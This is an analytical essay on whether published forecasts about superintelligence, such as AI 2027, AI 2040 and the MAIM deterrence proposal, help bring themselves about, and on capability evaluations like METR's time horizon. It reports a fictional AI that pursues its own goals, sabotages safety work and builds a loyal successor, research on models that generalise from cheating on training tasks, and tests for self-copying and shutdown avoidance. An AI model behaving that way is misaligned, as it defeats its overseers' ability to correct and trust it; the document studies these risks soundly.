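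In 2015, Altman believed that someone would build powerful AI, and Musk believed that DeepMind might do it badly. Amodei still holds a similar view, but his concern is authoritarian governments rather than DeepMind.

OpenAI's founding is one of the clearest cases of people acting on a forecast, because Altman gave it as his reason before the organisation existed. The founders also wanted the benefits of AI, and probably the money and prestige, so some of them might have started a laboratory anyway. The evidence that Anthropic's founders acted on a forecast is mostly Amodei's later explanation.

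Each new company made the forecast that others would build powerful AI more likely to come true, because it hired researchers, raised money and gave its competitors a reason to hurry. Whether the others were less careful is a separate question, and OpenAI's arrival did not make Google careless. The 2026 calls to slow down rest on a newer, different forecast, that the companies can hold back if they do it together. Those making the calls have persuaded one another to say so and to admit some inspectors, but they have not yet made the forecast come true.

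## Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and AI 2040

Before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, three other documents had brought forecasts about superintelligence to large audiences. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a contest between the United States and China and urged the United States to win it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) predicted a similar race and hoped to be wrong. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* in July 2026, a plan for avoiding the race that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction.

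### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner began by comparing OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. He estimated that each year companies used about three times as much computing power to train their best models, and that better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as useful, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Another four years might bring a similar jump, so he thought AGI was plausible by 2027.

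AGI could then do AI research. A company could run millions of copies at once, and Aschenbrenner thought they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence. He expected its owner to have a decisive military advantage, like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

He also argued that China could win. He expected Chinese leaders to realise what was at stake, build power stations and data centres quickly, and steal models and algorithms from American companies, whose security he considered poor. He urged the companies to guard their secrets and build their data centres in the United States or allied democracies. He predicted that the US government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project. He thought Americans would have time to make the technology safe if they led by a year or two, but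 not by only a month or two.

Aschenbrenner considered a treaty with China unrealistic while the race was close, because either country could gain a decisive lead by breaking it for a few months. His view implies that racing alone is worth more than shared restraint, which makes the two-state game a prisoner's dilemma. An official who accepts this view has a reason to race even if China has not started.

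Aschenbrenner's forecast is also hard to separate from his advice. He predicted a government project and wanted one, so a reader who believed the prediction could treat the policy as inevitable.

Ivanka Trump recommended "Situational Awareness" on social media in September 2024, two months before the commission that advises Congress on China proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI. But the commission had long worried about China, so the timing is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner persuaded it. Private companies were still building the most advanced AI in late 2026.

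### Betting on the forecast

Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund, named after the essay, that bets on AI. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund held about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. That month AI shares fell, and banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral. The fund sold most of its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel and was left with about $10 billion.

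The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investor with $100 in it on 1 January would have had about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 at the end of September. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) gives a larger figure, but the 92% measures the drop in the fund's reported holdings rather than its investors' losses.

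Aschenbrenner told investors that many of his predictions had come true but that the fund had also "learned how wrong we could be". The fund's losses are poor evidence against his forecast about AI, because they came largely from borrowing. A fund that borrows a dollar for every dollar of its own loses 60% when its holdings fall by 30%. Even so, he was planning to borrow again by November, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

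The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in other people believing that AI companies will grow. Its largest position is in Anthropic, which sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each. A week later they traded as low as $73.85. The fund also shows that he believes his forecast enough to risk a lot of money on it.

Buying existing shares probably does little to make the forecast come true. The payment goes to the seller, not the company, though higher share prices make it easier for the company to raise money. Even $45 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres.

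### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* tells a story, mostly month by month, about an invented American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In mid-2026, hawks warn China's leader that he can no longer ignore the race, so he commits to a large AI programme he had been avoiding. China later steals one of OpenBrain's models.

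In AI 2027, by September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but has developed goals of its own. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work and wants to stop using it. But the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

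In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity eventually dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes the other way and people stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a more hopeful ending that starts from the same point.

In AI 2027's race ending, China's leader becomes frightened of AI and offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop when it is winning, and the president agrees. The deal fails because American leaders underestimate the danger, not because they can't tell what China wants. Readers could easily miss this because much of the story's suspense comes from how close behind China is.

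AI 2027 says that its scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". A footnote mentions people who mix prediction with recommendation, "hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect", and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". The authors hope that what they describe will not happen. They don't offer the slowdown ending as a plan either, though they think slowing down is the better choice in the scenario's vote. The footnote shows only what they intended, because a forecast can bring about what it predicts against its author's wishes.

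The AI 2027 team was also less certain than the title suggests. In 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but that AGI would more likely than not come later. Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they traded some plausibility for detail. Each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true. Ten events in a row, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, have about an 11% chance of all happening.

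Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thinks such warnings do not undo the impression the story makes. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she and Jessica Dai argue that the story's smooth plot and its authors' credentials make the future seem inevitable. They wish the authors had shown readers where a different decision could change the outcome, and had published their policy advice alongside the story. The committee vote is one such decision, but few readers will ever be in a position to make it.

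### The bus driver

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, takes the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy seriously. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview, he told the journalist Jasmine Sun that AI companies might put *AI 2027* in their investor presentations and might cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, saying "But China!" or pointing to a less careful competitor. He said the worry "does keep me up at night a bit".

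The first of his two replies was that the companies already wanted to go fast and would find another excuse without *AI 2027*. This shared-cause explanation is fairly convincing for companies, since OpenAI's founders were citing a less careful rival in 2015. It is less convincing for officials who had not yet thought much about superintelligence, and they were among the people he hoped to reach.

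His other reply was that the public needs to know where AI is heading. He said it would be silly to tell everyone that a bus was heading for a cliff but forbid them to mention it in case the driver accelerated, and that the best hope was to get the driver to brake. This argument is persuasive if there is one driver, who has no reason to want to go over the cliff. But a race has at least two drivers, and each may speed up on hearing that the other is ahead. A warning has to convince both drivers that the cliff is there, whereas news of the other bus can be enough to make one of them accelerate.

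Huang writes that Kokotajlo also told her he didn't expect to influence powerful people very much. She thought he underrated his influence. Within weeks almost a million people had visited the website, and the authors had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. By the summer of 2026, Rodriguez and Cox, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put its readership in the millions.

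### What Vice President Vance took from it

The most powerful known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in May 2025 (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Kokotajlo had been the previous guest on Douthat's podcast, and Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," according to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*.

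Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Vance thought the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, and he hoped the Pope would.

Some readers took this answer as proof that *AI 2027* had failed. It was meant to make leaders consider stopping, and the vice president responded with the argument that leads to disaster in the story. Others were encouraged that he didn't dismiss a pause. Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, praised the vice president's "remarkably good thoughts" and believed he was really thinking about the problem.

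The interview doesn't show which lesson Vance learned from *AI 2027*. Douthat had mentioned "the arms race component" in his question before Vance brought up China. Vance had also expressed similar views in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, when he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. *AI 2027* may have added the idea that a pause might be necessary, since Vance did not dispute that AI could get out of control.

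His later remarks don't settle the matter. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he expressed unease in September 2026 about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, but neither worry is about a race. He had already raised the possibility in Rome that teenagers might come to prefer chatbots to human company.

Vance is also only one reader. Researchers could test whether people usually take away the warning or the race by giving *AI 2027* to a random half of a group of officials, then comparing the two halves' support for a pause and expectations of China. They could also test a version with the same dangers and a less prominent Chinese rival to see whether the race story weakens the warning.

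### A deal without trust

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends what governments should do. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan assumes America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they normally would, including by cheating when cheating benefits them. The plan's many predictions are about what would follow from those choices.

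The two countries agree because both fear losing control of AI. China is also behind, so a tie that both sides can enforce is better for it than the race it is losing. Neither trusts the other, so the agreement rests on control of chips:

1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They locate the existing chips, using customer records and the large amounts of electricity that data centres consume.
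3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

The authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China secretly used the remaining 1.5% to build a military AI, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

Such inspections can work even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so the deal doesn't need trust. In the earlier version of the two-state game, a state gets 4 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the other state to race too. Cheating then yields 5 if the inspectors miss it and 2 if they catch it, so it is worse on average than holding back if the chance of getting caught is above one in three. Each state can assume the worst about the other's intentions and still keep the agreement.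 A forecast that the other state wants to race would therefore do much less damage.

However, the deal can't last indefinitely. Alexander points out that arms control treaties tend to collapse, that the hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and that improving technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers. The two countries therefore keep raising the limit on their models' abilities, both at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them inside guarded data centres to work on alignment.

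### How readers received Plan A

A reader who disliked *AI 2027* but "vastly" preferred its successor wrote *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The reader warns that the full plan is too long for all but the most committed, partly because it has no executive summary. This is a practical problem because the plan needs two governments to adopt it.

Friedman makes a more serious criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which is that the plan attracts China with the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. These are access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the front. But a deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they can't settle what those promises should be, so two governments that both prefer a deal to a race could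 still fail to agree on one.

A commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, as the plan requires. The commenter thought that if they did, the US government would more likely take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands.

The authors know the politics are difficult. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. Alexander offers the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's own proposal would lead to a better outcome. Even if no one adopts it in full, the plan could be useful because it gives officials an answer to the claim that no agreement with China could ever be verified.

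### Stories in the training data

These documents could also affect the future without persuading anyone. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, including stories and arguments about AI. If most of these describe AI deceiving people or seizing power, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves and act accordingly when it plays the part of one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. *AI 2027* mentions the possibility, noting that ideas from science fiction seem to turn up in the behaviour of real systems.

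Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and varied how much of the text was about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI produced notably more misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about AI behaving well cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond, weakened these effects but did not remove them.

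The researchers chose what each model read, so no shared cause can explain the difference. This makes the experiment better evidence of a self-fulfilling description than anything available about governments. But the models were much smaller than today's leading systems, and the researchers added many documents written for the experiment, whereas *AI 2027* is one text among billions. Models may also behave differently on long real-world tasks than they do on test questions. The experiment shows that writing about AI as a whole can influence models, but not that *AI 2027* has made any model worse.

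*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises similar evidence from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models began to misbehave more generally after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Ordinary safety training made the models behave well in conversations but not when they acted as agents. Training the models on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being a bad AI eliminated the wider misbehaviour. What a model has learned about the meaning of an action can therefore affect its later behaviour.

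Kokotajlo is not very worried about this route. He told Sun that developers should remove *AI 2027* from their training data, but that nobody should trust a system whose safety depended on whether the story was in that data. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the crew should remove them but still refuse to board. He is right about systems powerful enough to take over. For weaker ones, the fall from 45% to 9% suggests that choosing the training text carefully is worthwhile. It would also be easier than asking people to stop writing about the dangers of AI.

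### The four questions

Beliefs could change how fast the United States and China pursue superintelligence and how much danger they accept, for the reasons given earlier about the wider race. The answers to the other three questions depend on the document.

*Situational Awareness* found readers in politics and finance, and Aschenbrenner, its author, invested billions of dollars of other people's money based on it. It is less clear whether any official acted on it. The push for a Manhattan Project fits his advice, but older American fears of China could also explain it. Aschenbrenner probably made an all-out race easier to imagine and to defend in Washington. His forecast also required China to join the race, and there is no good evidence that he made that more likely.

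Vance read *AI 2027*, and his answer in Rome suggests that he took both loss of control and Chinese competition seriously. No decision by him or anyone else in government is known to have resulted from it. *AI 2027* could make its own forecast more likely to come true if readers mainly remember that China is two months behind, or less likely if they remember what happens after the vote. So far there is too little evidence to say which effect is larger.

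It is unclear whether *AI 2040* has made its recommendation more likely to be adopted. The leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace two months after its publication, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had adopted the plan by early December 2026. If they do, the most important belief will be each government's confidence that inspectors can find the other's chips.

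## Mutual assured AI malfunction

The plan in *AI 2040* relies on inspectors to keep two governments from racing. States might also hold back without any agreement if each expected its rivals to wreck any project that came near superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the great powers are already in this position, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

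Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about Chinese competition. All three predicted that rivals would sabotage anyone who tried to win the AI race outright.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also gives advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether the paper predicted such sabotage or recommended it. A reader who defended the paper in a comment on their article conceded that it could have been clearer. In this reader's view, states can already spy on and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and they should keep it that way as the technology changes. Announcing MAIM only describes the situation if states already expect sabotage, but if they don't yet expect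 it, the announcement could help bring that situation about.

### Four premises

A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them too. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that rivals would not wait to see which happened, and that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". Katzke and Futerman had used much the same reasoning a few months earlier as an argument against racing. For the prospect of sabotage to deter anyone, four more things have to be true:

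1. Rivals can see a dangerous project coming.
2. They can disable it.
3. They can do so without starting a war that gets out of hand.
4. Each side expects the other to do it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories also guard their information poorly. But a rival can't learn what the models can do just by finding the data centre. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that reliable observation is harder than the original paper admits. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, which may keep growing after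 training.

A rival also has to know when to act. Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach any such line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI companies were already partway to intelligence recursion by autumn 2026, when METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

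Abecassis thinks waiting for full automation would leave almost no margin for error. He also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Disabling a project may be harder than finding it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that protecting data centres would take time a racing state could not spare. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which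 he acknowledges are a small sample, the two sides regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

The attacked state might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a serious enough cyberattack, so the United States could deter sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power risking war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked such a war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes.

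Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The conditions include knowing who attacked and being able to hit back after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that neither matters much for MAIM, because a state would sabotage a project before it became dangerous, not in revenge for an attack. Their reply doesn't address the doubts about red lines, visibility and whether sabotage would work.

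### What sabotage has to cost

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-state game, a state gets 4 if both hold back and 5 if it races alone. Suppose its rival would respond with sabotage instead of racing. Whether this threat deters the first state depends on how bad successful sabotage would be for that state.

| Effect of successful sabotage | Racing state's payoff | Chance of success needed to deter it |
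|---|---|---|
| The project stops | 4 | No chance is high enough |
| The project stops and the state loses what it spent | 3 | Above 50% |
| The conflict spreads beyond AI | 0 | Above 20% |

If sabotage only stops the project, a state that races ends up no worse off than if it had held back, so it may as well try. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made this objection in a 2025 commentary, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The three wrote that a state that halts its own programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers an attack.

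To succeed, the rival has to notice in time, be willing to act and do enough damage, so its chance of success is the product of those three chances. If each is 80%, the combined chance is 51%, barely enough to deter a state that would lose only its money. If each is 75%, the combined chance is 42%, which is too low to deter that state from racing.

Deterrence by denial means a state holds back because it expects to fail, while deterrence by punishment means it fears suffering more than it would gain. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, which is too weak a threat when a state could gain world dominance. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. He would prefer a much earlier red line, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily. This would delay some of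 AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for threatening sabotage, but it is weaker than the claim that nobody would dare to bid for dominance.

### How announcing MAIM could help to create it

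A state decides whether to race based on the chance of sabotage it expects, not the true chance. In the example where it would lose only its money, it races if its estimate is 40% and holds back if its estimate is 60%. A convincing paper could raise the estimate from 40% to 60%. Nobody would then attempt sabotage or find out whether it would have worked. Draghi's promise to buy bonds also worked without a purchase, but investors had better reason to believe his promise than governments have to believe that sabotage would work.

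Rivals also need to recognise the same red line, perhaps without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better a time than 11:40. Schelling called such answers focal points, and thought that limits in war work similarly. "No nuclear weapons" is an easier rule for enemies to settle on than "only a few". A red line at AI research without any human help has some of the same clarity, at least in theory, so naming it gives governments something to converge on.

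Deterrence also depends on common knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose China has secretly decided to sabotage any American attempt to rush to superintelligence, and American spies have found out. The Americans may hold back, but if Chinese leaders don't know that the Americans know, they may still expect an attempt and prepare to strike early. A public declaration by the Chinese government would make its decision common knowledge. A paper by three private citizens can make the idea of MAIM common knowledge, but it can't do the same for a government's intention to act on it.

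The paper's supporters promoted the idea to general readers in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published an endorsement urging policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats publicity as a policy option. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of a race to superintelligence. They should also build data centres away from cities, so that sabotage kills fewer people, and without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. Those who would rather the United States race should do nearly the opposite, by protecting data centres and threatening severe retaliation.

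Delaney also puts the likelihood of MAIM at about 25%. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how much depends on beliefs. If publicity raised the three probabilities to 80%, 70% and 70%, the result would be 39%.

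### How it could do harm

A government that learns to expect sabotage may protect its data centres instead of holding back on AI development. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, while promising not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. These proposals draw on the Cold War, when each superpower kept enough weapons safe from attack that neither could gain by striking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

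Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. A state that moves its computers underground for safety looks much like one preparing a bid for dominance, so each side's precautions can increase the other's fears, as in Jervis's spiral model.

Hardening data centres can also give other states a reason to attack early. Suppose a state sees a 20% chance that its rival will make a bid for dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 for the state. An attack means a loss of 10, counting the risk of war, and has an 80% chance of permanently removing the danger. If the state waits and attacks only if the bid comes, its expected loss is 6. If it attacks immediately, its expected loss is 14, mostly because the attack would probably be unnecessary. But if the rival is about to put its data centres out of reach, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20, and an immediate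 attack becomes the better choice. The rival may have started hardening its data centres only because it had read that it should expect sabotage.

Poor information would add to the danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side almost paranoid about the other's progress. Mazarr now thinks superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify a war. If he is right, a forecast of a sudden and decisive lead could frighten governments into attacks that actual progress in AI did not warrant.

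Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that a state that feared domination would consider an attack even without the paper. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it could neither steal the best models nor stop their development. They think discussing red lines in advance and starting with milder responses would make war less likely. They also note that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

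This is convincing about the agencies, but less so about political leaders, who would have to approve an attack and may not yet believe that superintelligence is possible. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* develops a framework of the pressures that lead states to preventive war and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI discussed a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and concluded that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Analysts therefore face an awkward choice between explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become and mostly keeping quiet about it.

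Staying silent about superintelligence also has a drawback. Rendall and colleagues expect that leaders who dismiss it as science fiction will be less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

### Have governments taken up the idea?

After Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, Mazarr judged that neither American nor Chinese officials seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese officials' views suggested that they saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

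American policy fits that judgement. The White House's "Winning the Race", published four months after *Superintelligence Strategy*, opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Officials would be unlikely to announce such a race if they expected rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, though they may have meant dominance of markets.

Chinese officials worry about American AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that it posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The argument for MAIM starts from such fears, but fearing American AI is very different from threatening to disable American data centres.

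American chip controls already slow a rival's AI without an attack. Abecassis asks why states have not gone further if they see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They may not believe in the threat yet, or they may expect to catch up. They may also have tried sabotage in secret, so the public record may be incomplete.

### The four questions

Beliefs could change the outcome because a threat deters only a state that believes it. But belief can't make sabotage effective or reveal a hidden project, and a state that discovered its rival's threat was empty could resume racing.

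There is little sign that the people who could act on the forecast believed it. Schmidt had influence in Washington, and specialists at RAND and elsewhere took the paper seriously enough to write detailed replies. But Mazarr's account of official thinking suggests that neither government had accepted the paper's central claim.

None of the paper's critics or defenders cites a government that restrained its AI programme, declared a red line or protected a data centre because of MAIM. Companies and governments have other reasons to improve security, such as preventing theft, so a hardened data centre would be weak evidence of MAIM's influence.

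The announcement has therefore not made the forecast noticeably truer. A joint statement by the United States and China about which projects they would not tolerate would make it truer, and a move to hidden or underground data centres would make it less true. Restraint alone would be harder to interpret because, as Delaney notes, an American government that gave way to Chinese threats might say it had slowed down because of its own worries about safety.

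## Capability evaluations made for safety

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do, and people worried about dangerous AI built several of the best-known ones as an early warning. Evaluations also help show how advanced an AI project is, which governments have to know if they threaten to sabotage a rival's project, as do treaty inspectors and companies that have promised each other to slow down. But a company in the lead may read a high score as a sign that it is about to win, and a company behind may read it as a reason to hurry. When scores rise steadily for years, readers extrapolate them into a forecast.

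### The time horizon

METR designed its first tests to detect the danger that someone could get a language model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, its founder, Beth Barnes, described giving the model a small program that let it run code for these tests.

METR is now better known for the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR measures it in three steps:

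1. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead.
2. It gives the model tools and has it attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert about 12 hours (its 50% horizon) and an 80% chance for one that takes about 70 minutes (its 80% horizon). The same curve implies roughly a 40% chance for a 24-hour task. The model itself does not work for 12 hours, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times also come from people new to the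 project, who are slower than someone who knows it well. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them.

Kwa and his colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by METR's November 2026 update, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer rate.

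The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. Only five of the 228 tasks METR used before November took people 16 hours or more, so METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR added longer tasks in the November update, but most of their human completion times are estimates. Successive doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

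Humanity's Last Exam, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests expert knowledge and reasoning instead of long projects. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper of the same name. They collected very hard questions from specialists in many subjects to give scientists and policymakers a common measure of progress. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The early scores were also low by design, since the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

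### Training for the test

Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good marks. This works best when a computer can do the marking, as it can for all of METR's original tasks (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). A company could therefore train a model for METR's test by building thousands of similar tasks, without seeing METR's own.

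If a model only memorises the answers, the test becomes less informative and the model becomes no more dangerous. But if practising on the test makes the model better at long software projects in general, the test has helped create the ability it was meant to detect.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which companies had explicitly targeted. Training for the tests would produce this pattern. But companies also had other good reasons to target programming, because programming tools earn a lot of money and help with AI research.

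Progress on work that a computer can't mark has been slower. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that METR still rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard expected of an employee. Practice on tasks that a computer can mark thus seems to raise test scores faster than broader ability, though the gains in programming are real.

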